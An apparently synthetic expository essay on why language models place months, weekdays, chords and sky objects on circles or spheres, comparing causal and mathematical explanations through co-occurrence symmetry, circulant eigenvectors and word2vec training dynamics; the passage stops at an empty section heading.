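# Symmetry Explanations of Learned Representations: Causal or Mathematical?

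## The claim that representations are circular because the data are cyclic

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. As it processes a sentence, it turns each word into a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that the lists for related words often form simple shapes, the best known of which is a circle. The lists for the months lie roughly on a ring in calendar order, with December next to January, and those for the days of the week do the same. The usual explanation is that the months are cyclic in the model's training text.

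The "because" in this claim could be causal, meaning that training on text with a cyclic pattern produced the circle in the model's representations. It could also be mathematical, meaning that, given the pattern in the text, a circle had to appear whatever the details of training.

### The observed circles

A word's representation is the list of numbers a model uses to encode that word. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the list has 2,304 numbers. Older systems such as word2vec give each word one fixed representation, called an embedding. In a language model, the representation also depends on the surrounding sentence and on the layer, the stage of processing where we read it.

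Researchers can't plot 2,304 dimensions directly, so they use principal component analysis. Each of the twelve months is a point, and the first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. The ring of months appears in two-dimensional plots that use two of these components as axes.

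Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these rings with a search that was not specific to calendars. They used a sparse autoencoder, which is an auxiliary network, to break the representations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B into many reusable vectors, then grouped the vectors by similarity. GPT-2 had a group for weekdays, one for months and one for the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had groups for the days and the months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked a kind of intensity that set the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone.

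A circle is suspect if someone chose the plane because it shows one. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, ran a check that doesn't require choosing a plane. They averaged the representations of each weekday, kept all the dimensions, and looked for the shortest closed tour through the seven averages. In every case, the shortest tour visited the days in calendar order. Seven points allow 360 closed tours, so this is unlikely to be luck.

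Engels and colleagues had noticed that phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the representation slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most 6.3 degrees for explicit clock times, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the representation about as far. When they moved a weekday's representation halfway along the ring towards the next day, the hour that the model predicted for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. On this evidence, only the arrangement of the seven points needs explaining, because the arcs between them mean little. Gupta and colleagues did not test the months.

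If the model needs the circle for something, that might explain why the circle exists. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B calendar sums ("Four months from January is"). They moved the representation of the starting day or month to another position on the circle and replaced everything off the circle with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as strongly as swapping the entire layer did.

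But *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) traced the calculation through Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and only then converts 14 into February. The two results are compatible if the circle encodes which month the question names and the arithmetic happens elsewhere. GPT-2 also has the circles, yet it gets only 10 of 144 month sums right. Calendar arithmetic is therefore a weak explanation for why the circle is there.

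### What it means for text to be cyclic

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give the most precise version of the explanation from the data. They start with a co-occurrence matrix, a table of how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance. They compute it from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting words as near each other if they are within sixteen words and giving closer pairs more weight.

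They look for a symmetry in this table. Something has a symmetry if it stays the same under some change, as a square looks the same after a quarter turn. For the months, the change is a shift that replaces each month with the next, and December with January. If the table is exactly the same after the shift, it is shift invariant. Each entry then depends only on how far apart the two months are around the year, so the entry for January and March must equal the entry for February and April, and also the entry for November and January.

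Shift invariance is a strong condition. It reduces a table for twelve months from 78 entries that could all differ (66 pairs of months, plus each month with itself) to seven free numbers, one for each distance from zero to six. The rule that assigns a value to each distance is the kernel, and in Wikipedia it falls off roughly exponentially as months get further apart.

Shift invariance is a property of how people write, and the calendar alone does not guarantee it. If writers treated December and January as the two ends of a list and seldom mentioned them together, the text would not be cyclic even though the year is. In real text the symmetry is approximate. Karkada and colleagues show some scatter among pairs of months at the same distance, and their fitted curve does not match the entries that pair a month with itself. The clearest exception is "May", which is also a common verb. Karkada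 and colleagues left it out when they chose the plane in which to view their word embeddings. In Gemma 2 2B the distortion fades once the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month.

The circle appears even without training a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, split Wikipedia articles into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contained. They then applied principal component analysis directly to the twelve columns for the months, and the months formed a circle. So the shape is already present in the word data, and a trained network's contribution is to reproduce it in its own representations.

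For the mathematical step, Karkada and colleagues prove that word embeddings built from a shift-invariant table have sines and cosines as their principal components. Plotting one slow sine against its matching cosine traces a circle. The proof covers only word embeddings. For language models, they compare the predicted shapes with those inside Gemma 2 2B and find a good match.

Their wording moves between the causal and mathematical senses of "because". They use causal verbs in the title, where symmetry "shapes" the geometry, and in a figure caption, where it "drives the formation of representational manifolds". But their main results are proofs, which establish what must be true if the assumptions hold.

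### Causes and unavoidable facts

The philosopher James Woodward explains causation in terms of manipulation, a view known as interventionism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) summarises it as the claim that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else in the system stays fixed. For example, a barometer's needle can predict rain but does not cause it, because forcing the needle down does not make it rain.

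On this account, Engels and colleagues showed that the circle is a cause of at least the model's answers to calendar sums, but they did not show what causes the circle. Showing that requires changing the training text, retraining the model and checking where its representations of the months end up.

On the rival view, mathematics can sometimes show that a physical fact is unavoidable. Among any thirteen people, at least two have birthdays in the same month. One could trace all thirteen births, but any other thirteen would also include two in the same month. Marc Lange, a philosopher of science, calls such explanations "distinctively mathematical".

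### Three why-questions

The question "Why are the months on a circle?" combines at least three requests for explanation, and much of the disagreement about causes and theorems arises because people don't separate them.

The single-model question is why this particular model places the months on a circle. It concerns one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), produced by one training run on one body of text.

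The regularity question is why trained models so often place cyclic concepts on a circle. GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B come from four different companies, and all of them place the months on a circle.

The matrix question is why the components of any shift-invariant matrix on a cycle are sines and cosines. The answer is standard linear algebra and doesn't depend on any model or text.

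The two questions need not have the same kind of answer. A causal answer to the matrix question makes no sense, because no intervention could give a shift-invariant matrix a different sort of component. The single-model question is about something that happened, so answering it seems to require a causal history.

In an experiment by Prieto and colleagues, cyclic data did not always produce a circular representation. They made artificial data with twelve features whose correlations were cyclic, like those of the months, and trained small networks to compress the data and reconstruct it. With only a few internal numbers, the networks arranged the twelve features in a circle. With six to ten, a network whose output stage sets negative values to zero placed the features in opposite pairs instead. With twelve, it stored each feature separately. The cyclic pattern in the data and the answer to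 the matrix question stayed the same throughout, but whether a network had a circle depended on its size and design.

That leaves only the regularity question contested. One possible answer is that the models have similar causal histories. Another is that their histories differ greatly but the differences don't affect the result, which sounds much more like the case of the thirteen birthdays.

### Does a symmetry explanation count as mechanistic?

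Most of the work on these circles belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand trained networks by examining their internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself rather than the software around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist rather than convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps.

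The symmetry explanation is falsifiable enough, since counting words could show that the table is not symmetric. It fits the rest of the definition less well. It starts from the statistics of a body of text, which lie outside the model. More seriously, one of its steps is a proof. The theorem about sines and cosines is not an event that occurs between the training text and the finished weights, so it cannot be a step in a causal process, although it may describe the result.

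Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanation with explanation by statistical relevance, by purpose and by general laws. They do not include mathematical explanation. Explanation by general laws is the closest to it, and Karkada and colleagues do refer to a "unifying principle", but a theorem about matrices is not a law of nature or of language.

Perhaps the list is incomplete, or perhaps the symmetry explanation is unfinished until someone adds an account of the training process. It does look unfinished as an answer to the single-model question, because a fact about all matrices of a certain kind cannot by itself explain one set of weights. The regularity question is different, because a complete causal account of Gemma 2 2B would include many details that are false of GPT-2, and those details would make it harder to see why both models have the circle.

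Whether the explanation is causal or mathematical affects how far we can extend a finding beyond the models researchers have checked. The models in these studies have at most eight billion weights, which is small by present standards. If the explanation is causal, a prediction about a much larger model, or one trained on a different kind of text, is only as reliable as the evidence that the same causes operate there, and any difference in training is a reason to check again. If it is mathematical, it applies to any system that meets the theorem's conditions, including designs nobody has built yet, but it doesn't support predictions about systems that fail a condition.

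Researchers differ in how broadly they apply the claim. Karkada and colleagues draw on a theorem to suggest that principles independent of task and architecture largely govern the geometry of representations. They extend the idea to colour, temperature and age, and tentatively to the cells mammals use to map space. Gupta and colleagues, who measured a single concept in three models, leave even colour for later work.

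## How shift-invariant statistics yield sines and cosines

The proof in Karkada and colleagues derives a formula for the position of each month from word co-occurrence counts. Most of it is linear algebra that holds for any shift-invariant table. This algebra only determines which shapes can appear, and a circle is one of them. For the circle to be the main shape, co-occurrence must also fall off with distance in a suitable way, which is a further fact about how people write.

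### From word counts to coordinates

Write Pᵢ for the probability that a word picked at random from the text is word i, and Pᵢⱼ for the probability that a pair of nearby words is i and j. If writers scattered words at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal Pᵢ times Pⱼ. The co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from that:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Two words that appear together as often as chance predicts get an entry of 0. Words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts get 0.67, and words that never appear together get −2. No entry can be above 2. For pairs not too far from chance, the entry is close to the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), an older measure that linguists call pointwise mutual information.

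A word-embedding method gives each word a list of numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two words' lists (multiply them entry by entry and add the results) is as close as possible to the two words' entry in M*. Karkada and colleagues rely on an earlier result that training word2vec approximately solves this problem.

The solution uses eigenvectors. Give every word a number, then replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, using that word's row of the table as the weights. Usually this produces a different pattern. For a few special patterns, the eigenvectors, it only multiplies every number by the same factor, the eigenvalue. Because the entry for January and March equals the entry for March and January, the whole table is a sum of contributions from its eigenvectors:

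M*ᵢⱼ = λ₁φ₁(i)φ₁(j) + λ₂φ₂(i)φ₂(j) + …

Here φ₁(i) is word i's entry in the first eigenvector, and λ₁ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue. If word i gets the coordinates √λ₁φ₁(i), √λ₂φ₂(i) and so on, the dot products reproduce the table. Words spread out further along coordinates with larger eigenvalues. An embedding with too few dimensions for all the eigenvectors keeps those with the largest eigenvalues, which gives the best fit possible with that many dimensions. The propositions assume enough dimensions for all of them. The months' relative positions then depend only on the twelve-by-twelve block of entries for the months, and once we subtract the months' average position, their principal components are the eigenvectors of that block.

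The main proof takes square roots of the eigenvalues and assumes that none are negative, but about half of those in the Wikipedia table are. Karkada and colleagues address this in an appendix. Word2vec learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, and with suitable starting values the word vectors have coordinates √|λ|φ. Their dot products then reproduce |M*|, which is the table with its negative eigenvalues made positive. The proof still holds if |M*| is shift invariant for the months, as it roughly is in Wikipedia.

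With this repair, the theorem's condition, strictly speaking, depends on more than the months. Anyone can check M* for the months by counting months, but |M*| depends on the counts for all 25,000 words in the vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues still fit their curves to the simpler table, M*. As a result, they usually get the overall size of the shape wrong, but the relative sizes of its components are about right.

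### Why the components are waves

The symmetry is an assumption that Pᵢⱼ equals PᵢPⱼ times some function of the distance between i and j. Some months can still be more common than others, because the assumption restricts only the ratio of Pᵢⱼ to PᵢPⱼ, the value expected by chance. Under this assumption, the entry of M* for two months is C(d), where d is the number of months between them and C is the kernel.

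January's row of the table is then C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on up to C(6), and back down to C(1) for December. Each later month's row is the previous one moved one place to the right. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. *Discovering Transforms* (2018), a tutorial on these matrices, derives their eigenvectors from the fact that shifting a pattern by one place and then multiplying by the matrix gives the same result as multiplying first and then shifting. When two operations commute in this way, and one of them has eigenvalues that are all different, they share eigenvectors. The shift's eigenvalues are all different, and its eigenvectors are waves that go round the cycle a whole number of times. So every circulant matrix has those waves as eigenvectors, whatever numbers are in its first row.

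We can also check this directly. Number the months from 0 to 11 and give month j the value cos(θj), where θ is some multiple of 30 degrees, so that the wave joins up with itself after twelve months. Now multiply by the table. The month d places ahead of j and the month d places behind it both have weight C(d), and

cos(θ(j + d)) + cos(θ(j − d)) = 2 cos(θd) cos(θj)

Every pair of terms therefore contains the factor cos(θj), which is the value we started with. What remains is the same for every month:

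λₖ = C(0) + C(1)cos(θ) + C(2)cos(2θ) + … + C(11)cos(11θ), with θ = 30k degrees

C(11) equals C(1) because December is one month from January. The sine is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue.

This gives the complete list for twelve months. With k = 0, every month has the same value, and subtracting the average removes this pattern. Each k from 1 to 5 gives a cosine and a sine. With k = 6, the values alternate between positive and negative. That makes twelve independent patterns, the most a twelve-by-twelve table can have. Proposition 1 in Karkada and colleagues states the result for cycles of any length and for grids that wrap around in several dimensions.

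A cosine and its matching sine have equal eigenvalues, so together they trace a circle rather than an ellipse. For k = 1, the months go round the circle once, spaced 30 degrees apart. For k = 2, they also lie on a circle, but consecutive months are 60 degrees apart and January coincides with July. For k = 5, the step is 150 degrees, so consecutive months are nearly opposite each other. The ring in calendar order that Engels and colleagues found is the k = 1 pair, but nothing so far implies that this pair should have the largest eigenvalue. The precise version of Proposition 1 explicitly leaves the order of the components undetermined.

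### Four items, three shapes

A smaller cycle shows how much this matters. Take the four compass points in the order north, east, south, west, and suppose that their co-occurrence is shift invariant. The table then has three free numbers: C(0) for a word with itself, C(1) for neighbours and C(2) for opposites. Apart from the constant pattern, there are three components. Two are the slow pair, in which north and south have the values 1 and −1 on one axis while east and west have 1 and −1 on the other. The remaining one is the alternating pattern, in which north and south are both 1 and east and west are both −1. The formula for the eigenvalues reduces to

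slow pair: C(0) − C(2), twice
alternating pattern: C(0) − 2C(1) + C(2)

Here are three made-up kernels:

| C(0), C(1), C(2) | Slow pair | Alternating pattern | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1 | a ring in compass order |
| 1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.3 | 1.5 | two clusters of opposites |
| 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | a regular tetrahedron |

With the first kernel, the slow pair dominates. The four points lie 0.67 from the centre when measured within one plane and only 0.16 above or below that plane, so they form an almost flat square, as four evenly spaced points on a circle would.

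The second kernel describes text in which writers mostly mention opposites together, as in "from north to south". The largest component is now the alternating one. North and south have the same position on it, as do east and west, so a one-dimensional embedding could not separate north from south. In the full three dimensions, north and south are 0.77 apart, as are east and west, while directions from different pairs are 1.34 apart.

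With the third kernel, all pairs of different points co-occur equally often, so the points are all equally far apart. Their variance is the same in every direction, so any plot of two principal components shows the tetrahedron from an arbitrary angle.

All three tables are perfectly shift invariant, but the ring appears only in the first case. This is because the slow pair has the larger eigenvalue exactly when C(1) is greater than C(2), that is, when neighbours co-occur more than opposites do. C(0) cancels out of the comparison. Karkada and colleagues make the same point about the months. Their fitted curve misses the entries that pair a month with itself, but this error adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, so their order doesn't change.

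In the second case, the four points still form a small square in compass order, in the plane of the second and third components. So "the months lie on a circle in some plane" is a weak claim, which almost any shift-invariant table would satisfy. It is even weaker for the tetrahedron, which looks like a square from three different directions, each with the points in a different order. Researchers have reported that the calendar ring is among the largest components, and that stronger claim depends on the kernel.

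So cyclic symmetry by itself does not entail a circle. Prieto and colleagues' small networks sometimes failed to form one because of their size and design. In the compass example, however, the embedding method stays the same and only the numbers in the text differ. The answer to the matrix question covers only sines and cosines in general, so explaining the circle also requires saying something about the kernel.

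### Why the slowest wave comes first for the months

Applying this to the months also requires the roughly exponential fall-off in co-occurrence that Karkada and colleagues measured in Wikipedia. In Corollary 2, they derive the consequences using a kernel that sums several exponentials, because a mention of January near April might refer to the January just past, the next one or one further away.

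The result is a formula for the size of each component. If positions on the cycle run from −1 to 1 and σ is the distance over which co-occurrence decays, the nth pair has the amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)), with kₙ = πn

for a cycle with many points. The amplitude shrinks as n grows, so the slowest wave is always the largest. There is an exact version for twelve points. If co-occurrence halved with each month of distance, the k = 2 pair would have 51 per cent of the eigenvalue of the k = 1 pair, k = 3 would have 31 per cent, and the alternating pattern would have 17 per cent. The first two components would then show the ring, and the rest would bend it. In three dimensions, the ring becomes the saddle shape that researchers have nicknamed the "Pringle", because the third component goes up and down twice a year.

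Karkada and colleagues checked the formula on a finer cycle by treating phrases like "January 1" as single words. When they plotted the embeddings of the 365 dates on various pairs of components, the points traced the curves that the corollary predicts.

### Sequences that have ends

How often two historical years co-occur also depends mostly on the gap between them, but years don't form a cycle. If the list starts at 1700, that year has no neighbour on one side, so the rows of the table are no longer shifted copies of one another and the argument from circulant matrices fails. Proposition 3 covers this case but requires an exponential kernel. Exponential decay satisfies a differential equation that turns the problem into the equation for a vibrating string, whose solutions are sines and cosines. The conditions at the two ends determine the frequencies, which are not whole numbers. The years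 end up on an open curve.

The kernel's form matters more for years than for months. Months form a cycle, so their components are waves whatever the kernel is, but years lie on a stretch with two ends, where the components are waves partly because the kernel is exponential. The Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the war years that the gap between two dates no longer determines how often they co-occur.

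Researchers often fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation, to predict something such as the year of an event. Proposition 4 shows that if the slower waves have the larger eigenvalues, a probe that uses only the r largest components can approximate a straight line by adding waves, much as a few terms of a Fourier series do. The bound on its squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for a line and 1/√r for a map. Karkada and colleagues proved this for the wrap-around case and tested it on the years 1900 to 2020, where the error fell at about the predicted rate. A successful probe for dates is therefore poor evidence that a model has a separate number line for time, because a few slow waves are enough for the probe to succeed.

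Uneven spacing is harder to treat. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance on the map, chose the kernel's two constants by eye, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The main patterns vary slowly across the country, and those in the word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B look similar.

The propositions don't cover Gemma, so the evidence for Gemma is that plots of its components look like the predicted ones, but some of what appears in those plots has other causes. Gemma splits years into digits, so its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 are similar, which no function of the gap between years would predict. Its largest component for the states, which Karkada and colleagues left out, mainly separates names that Gemma splits into two pieces, such as West Virginia, from the others.

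### How closely the months fit

Karkada and colleagues mostly show the fit in plots. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured it in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using text8, a 17-million-word extract of Wikipedia. They replaced each entry in the months' table with the average over all pairs of months the same distance apart, which makes the table exactly shift invariant. The averages accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the real entries (R² = 0.87).

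They then compared the position the theory predicts for each month with its position in the embedding, over the first four components. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two positions, which is 1 when they point the same way. The mean was 0.96. When they shuffled the names of the months, it was 0.35, which is above zero because they rotated the prediction to fit as well as possible before comparing. They also excluded occurrences of "May" that didn't pass their test for being the month, which left only 16 per cent of them. With all occurrences included, the mean was 0.90.

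Exact symmetry would give both members of a pair the same eigenvalue. In text8, the k = 1 pair has eigenvalues 2.17 and 1.59, and the k = 2 pair has 0.88 and 0.76. The ring is therefore somewhat stretched, but the two pairs are clearly separate and in the order expected from a decaying kernel. The typical step from one month to the next is 31 degrees on the first ring and 66 on the second, close to the 30 and 60 that the theory predicts.

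The two headline figures, the R² and the cosine, are less independent than they look. Storan and colleagues computed their embeddings as eigenvectors of the same table from which they had taken the averages, rather than by training a network. When that table is close to shift invariant and its leading eigenvalues are well separated, a high cosine follows by algebra. The R² is therefore the empirical finding, while the cosine shows that departures from symmetry of this size distort the ring only slightly.

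### Chords and the circle of fifths

Storan and colleagues' main contribution is to extend the theorem from cycles to other symmetries. A group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo, such as the twelve shifts of the calendar or all the rotations of a ball. They assume that M* stays the same when any operation in the group acts on both words of a pair, and prove that the components of the embedding come from the group's irreducible representations ("representation" has a different meaning in the rest of this subject). Irreducible representations are, roughly, the smallest sets of patterns for which every operation turns each pattern into a combination of patterns from the same set. For the shifts of a cycle, each sine and its matching cosine form such a set, and Proposition 1 is a special case of the extended theorem.

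A test of this on music used the 371 chorales of J. S. Bach and 24 chords, one major and one minor for each of the twelve notes. The group contains transposition, which moves every note up by the same interval, and inversion, which mirrors the notes and swaps major chords with minor ones. Unlike two shifts of the calendar, a transposition and an inversion can give different results depending on their order.

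Averaging the chords' co-occurrence table over this group accounted for 82.2 per cent of its variation. The averaged table has 19 free numbers, compared with 300 for an unrestricted table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. Transposition alone, with 26 free numbers, accounted for 83.0 per cent, so adding inversion lowers the share by only 0.8 percentage points. Five rival patterns that Storan and colleagues tried accounted for only 43.5 to 69.9 per cent. In the largest plane of the embedding, the predicted positions of the chords matched the actual ones with a mean cosine of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for shuffled labels. The mean cosine fell to 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two planes. As with the months, these embeddings are eigenvectors of the table itself, and Storan and colleagues say that the structure follows once the table has the symmetry.

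They also split the chorales in half and used one half to predict the embedding of the other. This test is more demanding because an accidental regularity in one half would not help with the other. With only twelve chorales to learn from, the symmetric table predicted better than all the alternatives, and the unrestricted one needed about fifty to catch up. With all the available chorales, the unrestricted table predicted slightly better.

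Bach's major chords are also a real example of the lesson from the compass points. They have the same cyclic symmetry as the months but a different kernel, so they form a different ring. The twelve chords form a cycle under transposition (C, C sharp, D and so on), just as the months do under a shift. In the largest plane, each semitone turns the chord by 150 degrees, so chords seven semitones apart, such as C and G, are neighbors. This order is the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to describe which keys are closely related. If the slowest wave dominated, as it does for the months, the chords would instead form a ring in semitone order.

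With this larger group, the major chords form one ring and the minor chords form another of the same size in the same plane. The symmetry does not fix the angle between the two rings. Unlike in the case of the months, the kernel also determines this angle, which depends on how often Bach put particular major and minor chords together.

Storan and colleagues found a similar pair of rings in ChordBERT, a small neural network trained on chord sequences, with a mean cosine of 0.91. They looked at its third layer because the pattern was strong there, and they estimated the kernel from the network's own representations of the chords. The match therefore shows that those representations are close to symmetric, but not that the symmetry came from the statistics of the music.

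### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a map of the night sky in language models with around 100 billion weights. In most of the models, they could decode the positions of stars and constellations from the representations, with a typical error of 12 to 21 degrees at best. They described the map as a curved surface, the sky sphere, and asked where it comes from.

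Storan and colleagues reanalysed the data, which cover 188 objects and seven models. If the co-occurrence of two stars depended only on the angle between them, the relevant group would be the rotations of a sphere, and the components would be spherical harmonics. These play the same role on a sphere as sines and cosines do on a circle, and they are grouped by degree. Degree one has three members, which are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, so plotting them gives a globe. Degree two has five members, which vary twice as fast, and degree three has seven.

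In Mistral Large 2, the largest components were mostly of degree one, the next group was mostly of degree two, and then degree three appeared. The mean cosine with the predicted positions was 0.92 for degree one and 0.73 for degree two, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. The same ordering appeared in five of the seven models. The reanalysis therefore describes the representation as spherical harmonics instead of the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported. This overstates the disagreement, because the degree-one harmonics are a sphere. The reanalysis adds further components to that sphere, just as the saddle shape adds a component to the ring of months.

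The fit is looser than for the months. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in how similar their representations are. More importantly, this comparison uses the model's representations instead of the co-occurrence table, so it does not show whether the model's training text had the symmetry.

Storan and colleagues looked for text with the right statistics in 24 old astronomy books. They kept the four in which nearby objects co-occurred significantly more often than distant ones, all of them guides that lead the reader from one part of the sky to the next. Embeddings from these books, 131,000 words in total, matched the sphere with a mean cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. The team's simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would produce a match as good as Mistral's, and a large model could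 well have read that much. But the team had selected the books for having roughly the right statistics. In text8, which is 130 times larger, the correlation between co-occurrence and closeness in the sky was 0.01. A model trained on the whole web reads far more general text than stargazing guides, and it may also have learned positions from catalogues that list coordinates.

The two models outside the five are a further reason for caution. Mixtral-8x22B is borderline. In GPT-OSS-120B, the angle between objects accounts for only 7 per cent of the variation, and the components follow no clear order, although a probe can still recover a rough map. Perhaps its training text contained less about the positions of the stars than the others' did. If not, something else in the model or its training must explain the difference.

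## How training produces the circle, and what happens when the data are altered

The theorem relates a table of word counts to the positions of the months, but a causal explanation is needed to describe how a network gets from one to the other. The time of year affects what people write about, their writing determines how often words appear near each other, and training adjusts the network's weights to fit those frequencies.

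The seasons affect which words appear near the name of each month. People mention skiing in connection with winter, so "ski" appears near "December" more often than near "August", while "hurricane" appears more often near "August".

M* summarises the text, so a change to the text changes the table by definition, not through a separate event, just as a change in one person's height changes the average. Word2vec doesn't use the table. It goes through the text pair by pair, moving the vectors of two words closer together when the words occur near each other, and apart when it has picked the two words at random. Over millions of pairs, these small moves add up to a steady movement in a direction that depends on the counts.

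### What a training step does

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out where this push leads. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the vectors fit the text. They replaced word2vec's loss with a simpler one that is nearly equal to it while the vectors are short, and they gave less weight to pairs of very common words. The loss then becomes

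L = (g/4) Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ − M*ᵢⱼ)² + constant

where wᵢ is the vector for word i and g is a fixed number. Training therefore amounts, approximately, to fitting the dot products to M*. This is the earlier result that the theorem about the months relies on.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the vectors in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For word i, this direction is

Σⱼ (M*ᵢⱼ − wᵢ·wⱼ) wⱼ

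If training starts from tiny random vectors, the dot products are negligible at first and only the M*ᵢⱼ terms matter. Each word's vector then moves by a weighted sum of all the vectors, with the word's row of the table as the weights. This amounts to multiplying the vectors by the table, so a pattern that is an eigenvector of the table keeps its form and grows at a rate that depends on its eigenvalue. Any other pattern is a mixture of eigenvectors, and the one with the largest eigenvalue soon outgrows the rest.

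This partly answers the objection that a proof about sines and cosines is not an event in training. The proof is still not an event, but it describes what happens in each one. If the vocabulary were just the twelve months and their table were shift invariant, an early training step would make a wave over the months larger without otherwise changing it.

The full course of training has a simple form. If x is the variance of the vectors along the kth eigenvector, then

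dx/dt = x(λₖ − x)

While x is small it grows exponentially, and it levels off at λₖ. From a starting value x₀, it reaches about half its final size at the time

τₖ = (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/x₀)

A component with half the eigenvalue takes about twice as long. The components therefore appear one after another, strongest first.

Suppose again that the vocabulary is just the months, that co-occurrence halves with each month of distance, and that every variance starts at one millionth. If time is scaled so that the once-a-year pair of waves has an eigenvalue of 1, that pair appears at about time 14, the twice-a-year pair at 26, the three-times-a-year pair at 41 and the alternating pattern at 71. The months would therefore form a flat ring first and a saddle later. At time 20, the variance of the ring is within 1 per cent of its final value, while the variance of the pair that bends it into a saddle is at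 5 per cent of its final value.

With exact symmetry, the sine and cosine grow at the same rate, so the months form a small ring that expands. Storan and colleagues found unequal eigenvalues in text8, 2.17 and 1.59. At those values, the weaker wave would take about a third longer to appear, and the months would lie close to a line for a while. Only a network that stopped training early would still show this effect.

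### How well the equations fit real training

The results depend on four assumptions: the simplified loss, the weighting of word pairs, tiny starting vectors, and training so gradual that every step reflects the whole text. Karkada and colleagues first solve the equations for vectors that already lie along the eigenvectors. They argue that random starting vectors turn towards the eigenvectors while still tiny, and that the same equations apply from then on. They present this as a derivation and leave a rigorous proof for later.

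To test the equations, they trained both the simplified model and ordinary word2vec on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional vectors. The simplified model's components grew largely as predicted, even with word2vec's usual larger starting vectors and noisy small-batch training. In both models, the top three components corresponded to biography, government and geography.

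On a standard test of analogies ("man is to woman as king is to what?"), word2vec scored 68.0 per cent and the simplified model 65.1 per cent. Vectors computed directly from the eigenvectors of M*, without training, scored 66.3 per cent. Vectors computed in the same way from the table of pointwise mutual information scored only 8.4 per cent, even though that table is the exact optimum of word2vec's loss when dimensions are unlimited. The table's entries approach minus infinity for words that almost never occur together, and those pairs dominate a least-squares fit. Training with limited dimensions ends up far from this optimum, so the optimum alone doesn't predict what a network learns.

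The order of learning, strongest component first, is less secure than the final result because it depends on how the loss weights the data. When Karkada and colleagues changed one ingredient of word2vec at a time, simplifying the loss made almost no difference to how the components grew. The clean separation between components came from the weighting of word pairs, and in ordinary word2vec the components mix a little as they grow. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), which analyses a simplified model of next-word prediction, includes a weighted loss under which the network learns all the components simultaneously.

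It also depends on the network having more than one layer of weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) had reported the same growth curve in linear networks, which only multiply and add. The networks learned to list the properties of items, such as that a canary can fly. With two layers of weights, a component of strength s took a time proportional to (1/s) ln(s/ε) to appear, where ε is its small starting size. With one layer, the factor 1/s disappeared and all the components emerged at about the same time. This is because two layers multiply each other, so a component that is large in one layer speeds up learning in the other, and a dot product of two learned vectors has the same effect.

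Saxe and colleagues also considered items arranged in a ring, where neighbours share more properties than distant items. They derived sines and cosines, from the lowest frequency to the highest. They used no text, so cyclic data can produce a circular representation without language.

Another of their experiments shows that the data alone do not determine the representation. They trained pairs of networks on the same data. When both networks started from small random weights, they ended up with nearly identical internal similarities between items. When both started from large random weights, they learned the same overall mapping from inputs to outputs, but their internal similarities differed. The small starting weights are therefore among the causes of the regular result, and a causal answer to the regularity question has to include them. An explanation that mentions only the symmetry of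 the data leaves them out.

None of these equations covers a language model such as Gemma 2 2B, whose many layers process whole passages. Karkada and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on the months, cite several studies in which language models learned simple correlations between words before more complex ones. If this is generally true, pairwise counts could shape a model's representations early, and later training could build on them. This makes it plausible that the word2vec account extends to language models, but the argument is much looser than the one for word2vec.

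### Removing the month-to-month counts

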